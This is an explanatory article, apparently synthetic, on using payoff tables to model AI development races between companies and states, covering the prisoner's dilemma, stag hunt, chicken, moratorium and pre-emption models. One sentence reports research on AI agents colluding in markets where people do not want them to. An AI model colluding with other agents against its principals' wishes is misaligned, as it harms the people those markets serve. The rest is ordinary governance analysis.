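# Normal-form games in AI safety: modelling developers, regulators and AI systems, and their incentives to comply or violate

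## How a safety problem is written as a table of choices and payoffs

In game theory, a normal-form game describes a situation where the results of each player's choice depend on what the others choose. It lists the players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of strategies. A small game fits in a payoff table, with one cell for each combination. Researchers on AI safety and governance draw up such tables for companies competing to release AI systems, regulators deciding whether to inspect those companies, governments that might sign an agreement and then cheat on it, and AI systems themselves.

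These researchers care about bad outcomes that can arise without bad intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the subject to include outcomes that none of the players may have intended. One example is a race in which every developer cuts its safety testing, though each would rather that nobody did. The normal form isolates what a single party gains by changing its own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. If a developer gains by breaking a safety rule that all the others keep, the rule needs a fine or an inspector to enforce it. Otherwise, the rule may hold without either.

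A game has players numbered 1 to n, and each player i has a set of strategies Sᵢ and a payoff function uᵢ. A strategy is a complete plan of what a player will do. In a game where everyone moves once and at the same time, it is the action chosen. A strategy profile lists one strategy per player, and each payoff function assigns a number to every profile.

### A table for two developers

Two developers, A and B, each have a new AI system close to release. Each can finish its safety testing or release early, so there are four possible outcomes. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The modeller then works out how A would rank the outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst.

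Suppose A cares most about reaching customers first and, after that, about avoiding an accident. A's best outcome (4) is to release early while B is still testing, because A is then alone on the market. Its second-best (3) is for both to finish testing and release safe products at the same time. Its third-best (2) is for both to release early, since they also arrive together but their products may fail. Its worst (1) is to finish testing while B releases early, because A then arrives late. B ranks the outcomes the same way, with the names swapped. Each cell below gives A's rank first and B's second.

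| | B finishes testing | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes testing** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The numbers represent the players' own evaluations of the outcomes, which is how the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses the word "payoff", and they need not be amounts of money. If A's staff would be miserable about causing an accident, or A's lawyers expect a ruinous lawsuit, A's payoffs should already reflect that.

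Comparing A's two payoffs for each of B's choices shows which action is better for A. If B finishes testing, A gets 3 by finishing and 4 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 1 by finishing and 2 by releasing early. A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player, so A's best response is to release early in both cases. Early release is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it gives A a higher payoff than finishing testing whatever B does. The same is true for B.

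A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a small table, the equilibria can be found by checking each cell. If both developers finish testing, A can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by releasing early, so that cell is not an equilibrium. If only A releases early, B can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by doing the same, so that cell is not an equilibrium either, and the same reasoning applies if only B releases early. The only equilibrium is the cell where both release early, because a developer that switched to finishing its tests would drop from 2 to 1. The model therefore predicts that both will release early, although both would prefer the outcome where both finish testing.

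All of this follows from the ranks, but only evidence about actual developers can show whether they rank the outcomes this way.

### The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken

The table above is a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call the restrained action (here, finishing the tests) "cooperate" and the other (releasing early) "defect". They label the four payoffs by letter: T, the temptation to defect alone; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) also gives the orders for the other standard games, two of which appear often in writing on AI.

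Suppose being first is worth less than A thought, perhaps because customers have learned to wait for a tested product. A now most prefers that both finish testing (4), and releasing alone drops to second place (3). The order is R > T > P > S, which is a stag hunt.

| | B finishes testing | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes testing** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A releases early** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

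The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters. In the version in *Ising model versus normal form game* (2009), each can catch a rabbit alone for a payoff of 1, the two together can catch a deer for 7 each, and a hunter who goes after the deer alone gets −1. Neither action is dominant, because each player's best response is to do what the other does. For two AI developers, this gives two equilibria, one where both test and one where both release. Which one occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other, not on the ranking of the payoffs alone, so a developer willing to finish its tests may still release early because it doubts its rival will do the same. Reassurance can therefore be enough to get both to test, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would require a change in the payoffs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) state in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*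 that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of those that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

The first table becomes a different game if two early releases would be a disaster, say because an accident would set off a public backlash that closes the market to both developers. The payoff for two early releases falls to 1, and the payoff for finishing the tests alone rises to 2. The order is then T > R > S > P, which is the game of chicken (biologists call it the snowdrift or hawk-dove game).

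| | B finishes testing | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes testing** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A releases early** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each developer now wants to do the opposite of the other. The game has two equilibria, and in each, one developer releases while the other keeps testing. One developer is expected to give way, but the payoff rankings don't determine which. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will release no matter what. If both succeed and neither backs down, both release, and they end up in the worst cell of the table.

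Chicken also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each developer chooses among its actions with fixed probabilities. If we treat the ranks in the last table as quantities, each developer finishes its tests half the time in this equilibrium. Against such an opponent, testing yields an average of 2.5 (the mean of 3 and 2) and releasing early also yields 2.5 (the mean of 4 and 1), so neither developer gains by changing its probabilities. Both would then release early a quarter of the time.

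A real situation is easy to misclassify, because changing the order of two payoffs can change the game. If the two middle payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma swap places, so that T > P > R > S, the game becomes deadlock. Defection still dominates, but both players now prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so there is no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game whose single-round payoffs have this order. In one round, an unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe one and 2 against another unsafe one, while a safe player earns 1 against another safe one and 0.6 against an unsafe one. A modeller who used only these payoffs would miss the dilemma, which appears in the totals for the whole race, where unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe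 expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss. Mutual safety therefore pays more once the risk passes about 13 per cent (1 − 59/68).

These games are also a small sample of the possible two-by-two games. If each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties, there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible tables. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) reduces these to 144 by ignoring the labels on the actions, and to 78 by also ignoring which player is which. Only 12 of the 78 are symmetric, meaning that both players face the same choice with the same payoffs. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, sorts the 144 by how many equilibria they have in which neither player randomizes. Of these games, 108 have exactly one, 18 have two, and 18 have none. In the last group, one player would always do better by switching actions, so the only equilibrium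 is mixed. An example is the game between a developer who wants to cut corners undetected and an inspector who wants to catch violations without inspecting every day.

### Who is a player, and what can they do?

The modeller must first decide who the players are. Askell and colleagues use two AI companies, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses two states. Both models give each large organisation a single ranking of outcomes, as if it were one person, even though the people inside it disagree. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as driven by profit alone. They say they do not find this plausible and use it as a kind of worst case. They also warn, as modellers seldom do, that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling.

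A payoff table covers only the people the modeller includes as players. The public is not a player in any of the tables above, so an accident counts only as far as it hurts A or B. Cooperation between the players can therefore harm everyone else. A price war has much the same structure as a race to cut safety testing, as Askell and colleagues point out, but consumers benefit when the firms fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) has a separate heading for collusion, where AI agents cooperate in settings such as markets in which people do not want them to, alongside miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate) and conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate).

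The list of actions is also a simplification. Responsible development comes in degrees, but Askell and colleagues treat it as a yes-or-no choice for convenience. They concede that a company might under-invest in safety without deciding to, and that a vague agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. "Finishes testing" in the tables above has the same problem, because somebody has to decide when testing is finished.

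A verbal account of a risk rarely settles how each player ranks the outcomes, even when the players and actions are clear. To build a set of test scenarios for language models, *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took 1,612 entries from a public catalogue of AI risks and had a language model, GPT-5.1, decide which of six standard two-by-two games could describe each one. The model classed 604 entries as real interactions between several parties, and those fitted 3.01 games each on average. Its instructions were to be generous about fit, so the figure probably overstates the ambiguity. Once each scenario had been written out with every outcome described, two human readers working separately gave the same game to 26 out of 30. The judgement lies in filling in the players' preferences, after which the structure is plain enough.

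### Ranks or quantities

Ranked payoffs are enough to find best responses, dominant strategies and equilibria without mixing. Finding them only requires comparing A's payoffs within a column and B's payoffs within a row, so changing the numbers doesn't affect the result as long as their order stays the same.

If payoffs only rank outcomes, changing a number matters only when it changes the order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the case for a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain. Their first table gives a state 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the other races, and they ask readers to put little weight on anything but the order. They then argue that a mutual race carries catastrophic risks, and lower its payoff from 2 to 1. The order stays the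 same, and racing still dominates because 1 is more than 0. Lowering the payoff below 0 would turn the game into chicken. They mention that the risks might be worse than a rival's victory, but set that possibility aside. Their case against racing rests in large part on the claim that a state can influence whether its rival races, which a table of simultaneous and independent choices leaves out.

Quantities become necessary as soon as a player weighs up chances. Let p be the probability that A gives to B's finishing its tests. Askell and colleagues take it to be rational for A to cooperate when the expected payoff from doing so is higher, which in the letters above means

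p × R + (1 − p) × S > p × T + (1 − p) × P.

This condition never holds in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever p is, because T beats R and P beats S. In the stag hunt it holds when p is high enough. If the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are treated as quantities, A should finish its tests when it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If testing alone is ruinous, so that its payoff is −5 instead of 1, the ranks and the two equilibria stay the same, but A needs to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that B will finish its tests. Two modellers could therefore agree on the order of outcomes and still disagree about whether a developer with moderate trust in its rival would comply.

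Adding up the players' payoffs also requires quantities, and A's units must be comparable with B's. In the chicken table above, the total is 6 whether both developers test or one tests and the other releases. In Cobben and colleagues' chicken scenarios, mutual cooperation had the highest total outright in 61 per cent and tied for it in another 33 per cent. It had the highest total in all 490 of their prisoner's dilemma scenarios. They also redrew the payoffs at random while keeping every rank in place (and, in the prisoner's dilemma, keeping twice R above T plus S). The outcome with the highest total changed in 67 per cent of draws for chicken and in none for the other five games. A claim about which outcome is best for the two developers together is therefore fairly safe in a stag hunt, but in chicken it is rather sensitive to the exact payoffs.

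### The size of the table, and the alternative to it

Each number in a payoff table is a claim about how much a player values an outcome. A table for two players with two actions each holds eight numbers, two in each of four cells. With n players there are 2ⁿ cells and n numbers in each, so the modeller must supply n × 2ⁿ numbers: 24 for three developers, 10,240 for ten, and about 21 million for twenty. If each player has m actions instead of two, the count is n × mⁿ.

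Modellers can keep the table small by assuming that the players are largely alike. If all ten developers are identical, and each cares only about how many of the others release early, then 20 numbers are enough, one for each combination of a developer's two actions and the zero to nine others who release early. Cobben and colleagues suggest another method, reading a two-player table as a slice of the larger situation, with everyone outside the pair held fixed. Both methods remove the differences between a leading developer and a trailing one, or between a regulator and a firm.

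The other main way to write a game is the extensive form, a tree that shows the order of moves and what each player knows when moving. Any finite tree can be converted to a table if each strategy is a complete plan. For example, if B sees A's choice first, B has four strategies instead of two (always test, always release, copy A, or do the opposite of A). The table doesn't show the order of moves, so it also hides the difference between a credible threat and an empty one. Cobben and colleagues deliberately leave out timing, reputation and private information to isolate the conflict between what is good for one party and what is good for both. They list inspection games and human oversight of AI among the cases that their symmetric one-move tables do not capture.

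## Two developers: what the payoffs say about racing and restraint

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma are claiming that racing is dominant and that both sides would be better off if neither raced. Either claim about the payoffs can be false. *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a prize essay about agreements between states, makes the same general point that what states stand to gain or lose by cooperating or defecting determines which game they are in.

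### One prize and two chances of catastrophe

Two developers compete for a prize worth 10 (all numbers in this example are invented). Each can restrain itself by finishing its safety work before release, or it can race. If both make the same choice, each expects half the prize. If only one races, it expects 8 and its rival expects 2. Racing may also cause a catastrophe that leaves both developers with nothing. The chance of this is zero if neither races, d₁ if one races, and d₂ if both race. Multiplying each payoff by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives this table.

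| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 2(1 − d₁), 8(1 − d₁) |
| **A races** | 8(1 − d₁), 2(1 − d₁) | 5(1 − d₂), 5(1 − d₂) |

Two comparisons determine which game the developers are playing. If B restrains, A gains by racing when 8(1 − d₁) > 5, or d₁ < 0.375. If B races, A gains by racing too when 5(1 − d₂) > 2(1 − d₁), or d₂ < 0.6 + 0.4d₁. Four pairs of probabilities give four different games. As in the previous section, T is the payoff for racing alone, R for mutual restraint, P for mutual racing, and S for restraint alone.

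| d₁ | d₂ | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 5 | 4 | 1.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Chicken |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | Restraint is dominant |

In the first case, both developers race and expect a payoff of 4 each, though both would expect 5 if they showed restraint. If racing carried no danger, it would still be dominant, but two racers would also expect 5 each, so there would be no dilemma. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if racing carries some danger, but not too much.

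The second case is barely a game of chicken, because a developer facing a racer gets 1.6 by holding back and 1.5 by racing. In the mixed equilibrium, each developer races with probability 14/15, and the chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. If one reliably held back while the other raced, it would be 20 per cent. In the stag hunt, as in the earlier one, holding back is the better choice once the rival is more likely than not to hold back too.

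Only d₁ affects the temptation to race alone. If d₁ stays at 0.1 while d₂ rises to 1, an all-out race is certain to end in disaster, but a developer still gains 2.2 by racing against a restrained rival. Showing that an all-out race would be a disaster therefore does not show that mutual restraint would last, because it lasts only if racing alone is dangerous enough to the racer itself.

The example also treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the prize. If its payoff is −c instead of 0, a developer no longer gains by racing alone once d₁ exceeds 3/(8 + c). With c at 10 the threshold falls from 37.5 to about 17 per cent, and with c at 100 it falls below 3 per cent. Two people who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about which game the developers are playing, because they disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be.

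### Five changes that favour restraint

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make AI developers more likely to cooperate. Four of them change a payoff, and the fifth changes p, the probability a developer assigns to its rival cooperating. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying each factor on its own to the prisoner's dilemma in the example, where T = 7.2, R = 5, P = 4 and S = 1.8.

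| Factor | What changes | Effect on the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | None, since racing pays more at every p |
| Shared upside | R rises | Stag hunt once R is above 7.2 |
| Low advantage | T falls | Stag hunt once T is below 5 |
| Low exposure | S rises | Chicken once S is above 4 |
| Shared downside | P falls | Chicken once P is below 1.8 |

R would rise if customers paid more for tested products when every firm tests, and S would rise if a fund compensated a developer for waiting while its rival released. These changes have different effects because a developer compares R with T when its rival shows restraint, and S with P when its rival races. Restraint becomes dominant only if it becomes the better choice in both cases, so at least one payoff in each pair has to change.

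The effect of each factor also depends on the others. A developer weighs R and T by p, and S and P by 1 − p. Raising the reward for mutual restraint therefore has the most effect between developers who already trust each other, while compensation for being left behind has the most effect between developers who don't. A larger shared downside is the riskiest of the five to rely on, because it makes the worst outcome worse, and in chicken the players can still end up there.

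### A moratorium between a frontrunner and a laggard

Published models give similar results with fewer free choices. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two identical countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. In the model, exactly one country reaches AGI, and accelerating makes the result riskier. The countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration. When the perceived costs are larger than the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. This is the same change as from the first row of the example to the third.

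Real rivals are rarely identical. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant work) or to pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

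The model starts from the chance of winning. Let Δ be the frontrunner's lead in capability and σ the amount of uncertainty. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

With no lead this is 50 per cent. With a lead of 0.2 and σ at 0.1, it is 88 per cent.

A state that races while its rival pauses accepts a safety level s below 1, and its odds of winning grow by a factor of e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. The model uses s = 0.85, so a racer who wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A state that wins after pausing has no such risk. With σ at 0.1, racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5. This raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent for a state level with its rival, and from 12 to 38 per cent for a state 0.2 behind.

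A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Loss of control costs both states C, whoever caused it, and C can be larger than 1. Let q be the chance that the rival wins when both states make the same choice. A state should then answer a pause with a pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and answer a race with a pause if

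C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Putting in W = 1, σ = 0.1 and s = 0.85 gives the following ranges for C.

| Equilibrium | No lead | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.59 | C below 1.35 |
| Either both race or both pause | 1.59 to 8.86 | never |
| Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Both pause | above 8.86 | above 3.56 |

Roussel and colleagues call these four outcomes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. Trust is a stag hunt. Subversion has no counterpart in a symmetric table. In Subversion, the frontrunner would probably win anyway and has little to gain from cutting corners, while the laggard can triple its chances of winning by doing so. A frontrunner that pauses in this range is acting in its own interest, but the laggard won't follow its example.

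A smaller prize for the winner makes pausing easier. With W at 0.7 instead of 1, and no lead, mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium at a C of 0.81 instead of 1.59. More uncertainty has a similar effect, and doubling σ lowers the figure to 0.76. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In its equations, though, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. When luck matters more, a given gain in speed adds less to a state's chance of winning.

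Even when both states observe the moratorium, one of them eventually reaches superintelligence, and does so safely. The model therefore compares a race with slow, perfectly safe development. A ban under which nobody builds the system, or a pause that reduces the danger without removing it, would need different payoffs.

The 15 per cent is also an assumption. It is supported by surveys in which between 38 and 51.4 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. Those figures don't measure the difference in risk between racing and pausing, which the model requires. With no lead, lowering the risk to 5 per cent raises the C at which a mutual pause first becomes an equilibrium from 1.59 to 2.93. It also lowers the C above which both states pause, whatever each expects the other to do, from 8.86 to 5.16, because in the model a smaller cut in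 safety brings a smaller gain in speed.

Nobody has measured C for any government. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are signs of concern, but a public poll doesn't show how a government would weigh the danger against a lead over its rival. Policies that respond to concern can also be reversed. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump later revoked, and they concede that competition still dominates.

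They list further limits of their model. Each state moves only once, knows the size of the lead, and agrees with the other on C. Neither has a middle option, such as racing with more safety work, and each acts as a single decision-maker, without elections or internal rivals. The contest also stops as soon as one side wins. Based on an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, they expect that adding more states would shrink the range in which pausing is rational.

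### Pre-emption when both sides bear the catastrophe

In the moratorium model, a large enough C makes both states pause. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, Tan (2026) finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when a player deploys AGI. Both results follow from their assumptions, and they differ because the two models describe the choice differently.

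Tan's players are two states close to being able to deploy. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The AGI is worth V if it is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and this happens with probability π. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each side D. Deployment costs the leader I. If f is the follower's share of the benefits, the payoffs are

Leader: (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I

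Follower: fπV − (1 − π)D.

A player prefers to lead when the first line is larger than the second. The disaster term appears in both lines and cancels, so the comparison does not depend on D. If f is below one half, leading is better whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2f)π].

With I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 100 and f = 0, leading is better than following once V passes 12.5. At V = 20, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so a player deploys to lose less. If D is 1,000, the figures are −194 and −200, and deploying is still better by 6.

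A player who deployed only when the expected gain outweighed the expected loss would wait until V reached 37.5 in the first case and 262.5 in the second. Tan calls the range between the V at which players start deploying and this break-even point the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster widens the region by raising the break-even point without changing when players start deploying.

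The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if a player waits. Tan compares only the two cells in which exactly one side deploys. If neither side deploys, both get about 0, which is better than −14. A player who expects its rival to hold back should compare deployment with that outcome, and D would then count in full. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default, and contrasts this with Abraham and colleagues, whose countries choose before the race begins. The same distinction explains the paper's comparison with nuclear deterrence, where waiting preserves the status quo and a larger D does discourage a first strike.

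The cancellation also requires both sides to be equally safe. Suppose a player believes its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 per cent. With D at 100, the expected loss from letting the rival go first rises from 20 to 30, and the threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to zero. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so among players who think themselves safer than their rivals, those who fear disaster most have the strongest reason to hurry. If two players each believe they are the safer one, both will rush, even though at least one is wrong. Tan doesn't pursue the reverse case, but by the same formula a player who puts its rival's chance at 90 per cent should wait until V reaches 25, or longer if D is larger.

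Two of Tan's remedies change the payoffs directly. If the leader had to share the benefits, f would rise and the gain from being first would shrink. In the numerical case, a 40 per cent share raises the threshold to 62.5, the level that a planner who counted the disaster's cost to both sides would choose. A regulator could instead make the leader post a deposit. Tan puts the necessary amount at 2D and concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. That figure assumes that the leader loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be misaligned. Tan's text describes a stricter rule, under which a developer who deploys without a safety certificate loses the deposit whatever happens afterwards. The loss is then certain, so the deposit need only be 2(1 − π)D, which is 40 here instead of 200.

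The model has two identical players who learn about safety at the same exogenous rate and would suffer equally from a disaster. Tan lists these as limitations, and argues that the cancellation would still hold with more players. The model is set in continuous time, with a value V that grows randomly, but the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. As evidence that the race has this structure, Tan mentions OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team in May 2024 and the acceleration of work in the United States and China. Both are consistent with the model, but also with developers thinking the risk was small.

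### Which payoff each side disputes

Most of the public argument over whether the United States and China should hold back on AI development is about the payoffs in these tables, even when nobody writes them down.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both states. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if neither state gains by racing while the other holds back, so T can't exceed R for either. In the invented example, both governments would have to put d₁ above 0.375. Even then, they could be in a stag hunt, where each also needs grounds to expect restraint from the other. The second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, is relevant to that expectation because it argues that frontier development can be constrained in ways that independent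 auditors can check.

Those who think the dilemma is real put T above R. Exame's *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026), a column in a Brazilian business magazine, argues that acceleration is the dominant strategy for the big AI companies however much their executives believe in the risks. This doesn't follow if a catastrophe would also hurt the companies, because a strong enough belief in the risk would then put T below R. But the column also says the risk from a badly calibrated model falls on third parties. If all of the harm fell on others, the racer's payoff would not include it, and racing could be dominant at any level of danger. The disagreement with Martin and Kelly would then be about who bears the harm. A state has more reason than a company to count harm to its own public.

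Others stress S, the payoff for holding back alone. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, in The Indian Express, describes a collective action problem among firms and again among states, in which restraint by one may give its rivals the advantage. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that opposes the winner-takes-all view, quotes a commentator who sees no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, because the other side wins and you lose. On the commentator's view, S is near zero and T is near the whole prize. In the example, a developer who expected to win all 10 by racing alone would be tempted to race as long as d₁ was below 0.5.

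Several writers answer that the prize for racing alone is smaller than this. Babic and Wong, in Fortune (2026), call "AI race" a misnomer, because a race between two parties usually involves something they cannot both enjoy. An article in Lawfare argues that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds up the rivals too, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning would bring a decisive advantage. If a lone racer in the example expected 6 instead of 8, and its rival 4 instead of 2, the temptation would end at a d₁ of about 0.17. The case with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, which was chicken, would become one in which restraint is dominant. Evidence on how fast rivals catch up therefore matters as much as evidence on the danger in deciding which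 game applies. That evidence is stronger for commercial products than for a military advantage that a state might use before anyone caught up.

A different objection is that the danger is too small to justify holding back, or that one side thinks so. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies believe rapid AI self-improvement is a long way off, that policymakers seem to agree, and that neither therefore has much reason to slow down. Suppose the United States sees the stag hunt in the example, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, while China sees no danger. Racing is then dominant for China, which expects 8 instead of 5 if the United States restrains itself and 5 instead of 2 if the United States races. The United States knows this and races too, because it expects 2 from racing and 1 from restraint. American promises of restraint would not change China's choice,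 but evidence that persuaded Chinese officials of the danger might. Chan sees limited signs of a shift in Beijing, including over cybersecurity.

The laggard may also reject the payoff of 5 that the example gives each side for mutual restraint. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. If a freeze gave the leader 7 and the laggard 3, the leader would be tempted to race alone only until d₁ reached 0.125, but the laggard would be tempted until it reached 0.625. The problem is worse in the moratorium model, where a laggard that is 0.2 behind and agrees to pause keeps only its 12 per cent chance of winning. Salib wants the United States to be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. A credible threat would reduce the payoff the laggard expects from refusing.

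It is less clear whether a close race helps or hinders a deal. Goldstein and Salib argued in Lawfare in March 2025 that racing is against both countries' interests, especially when the race is close. Roussel and colleagues associate near-parity with pre-emption, but their equations support part of each view. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause once C passes 1.59, whereas a lead of 0.2 raises that threshold to 3.56. But equal rivals can also stay stuck in a mutual race until C reaches 8.86, so a deal between them depends more on trust.

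Some opponents of a deal accept that mutual restraint would be better but doubt that it is achievable. NIPP (2026), a paper from the US National Institute for Public Policy, asserts that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat", expecting Americans to obey the rules while its own developers ignore them. Another NIPP analysis points to what it describes as China's history of taking the benefits of trade agreements and avoiding the burdens. A record on trade is some evidence about reliability, but cheating on those agreements carried no risk of catastrophe for the cheater. These opponents are arguing that p is low, and whether a low p justifies racing depends on the game. In the stag hunt above, a state that expects cheating should race, however frightened it is of AI. In the fourth case, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, it should hold back even if it is certain that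 the other side will cheat.

Wagman (2026) says in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in place of trust. That condition describes a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the brakes would have to change the payoffs as well as provide that confidence. In September 2026, the two governments agreed only to a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that neither step restrains development or comes with verification or enforcement. At most, these steps could change each side's beliefs about the danger and the other's intentions.

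## Races over many rounds and in populations of developers

In the models above, each side chooses only once. Real development takes years, and a developer that sees a rival cutting corners can start doing the same. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds and examines which behaviour spreads when developers copy those who do best. Later papers use the same model to study sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments.

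### The payoffs of one round

Two teams compete for a prize B, awarded to the first to complete W steps of development. In every round, each team plays Safe or Unsafe. A safe team completes one step and pays a cost c for its safety work. An unsafe team has no safety cost and completes s > 1 steps. The teams also earn b per round between them from selling intermediate products, split in proportion to their speeds. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a team's payoffs for one round are as follows.

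| Own action | Rival's action | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | 2 |

These are the single-round payoffs of the deadlock game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Over the whole race, a team that plays Unsafe in every round has a probability d of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and the probability is d/2 for a team that plays Unsafe in half the rounds.

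### Whole plans as rows and columns

A race of many rounds can be written as a normal-form game if each row and column is a complete plan for the race. The full table would be enormous, because a plan has to give an action for every sequence of the rival's earlier moves. Even a three-round race allows 128 plans. Han and colleagues use only three plans. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their action, while Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then repeats whatever the rival did in the previous round.

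The payoff in each cell is an average per round. Two safe teams finish together after W rounds, so each gets B/(2W) per round from the prize, plus 1 from the market. An unsafe team needs only W/s rounds. It takes the whole prize against a safe rival, worth sB/W per round, and half that amount against another unsafe team. The modeller then multiplies everything an always-unsafe team earns by 1 − d.

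With B = 10,000, W = 100 and d = 0.6, the row plan's payoffs are these.

| | Always Safe | Always Unsafe | Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 61.0 | 30.8 | 60.8 |
| **Conditionally Safe** | 51 | 2.0 | 51 |

Always Unsafe is the dominant strategy, but two teams that follow it get 30.8 each, although two safe teams would get 51 each. This makes the repeated race a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the single round is a deadlock.

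Conditionally Safe does hardly better than Always Safe. In most repeated dilemmas, copying the rival's last move protects cooperation because a defector gains only once before the other side retaliates. In this race, the unsafe team gets half a step ahead in the first round and keeps that lead, because the copier then only matches its speed. Retaliation cuts the unsafe team's market income from 2.4 to 2 per round, which is little compared with a prize worth 150 per round.

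### When mutual safety pays more

If the prize dwarfs the round payoffs, the market terms can be ignored. Two safe teams then do better than two unsafe ones when

B/(2W) > (1 − d) × sB/(2W), which simplifies to d > 1 − 1/s.

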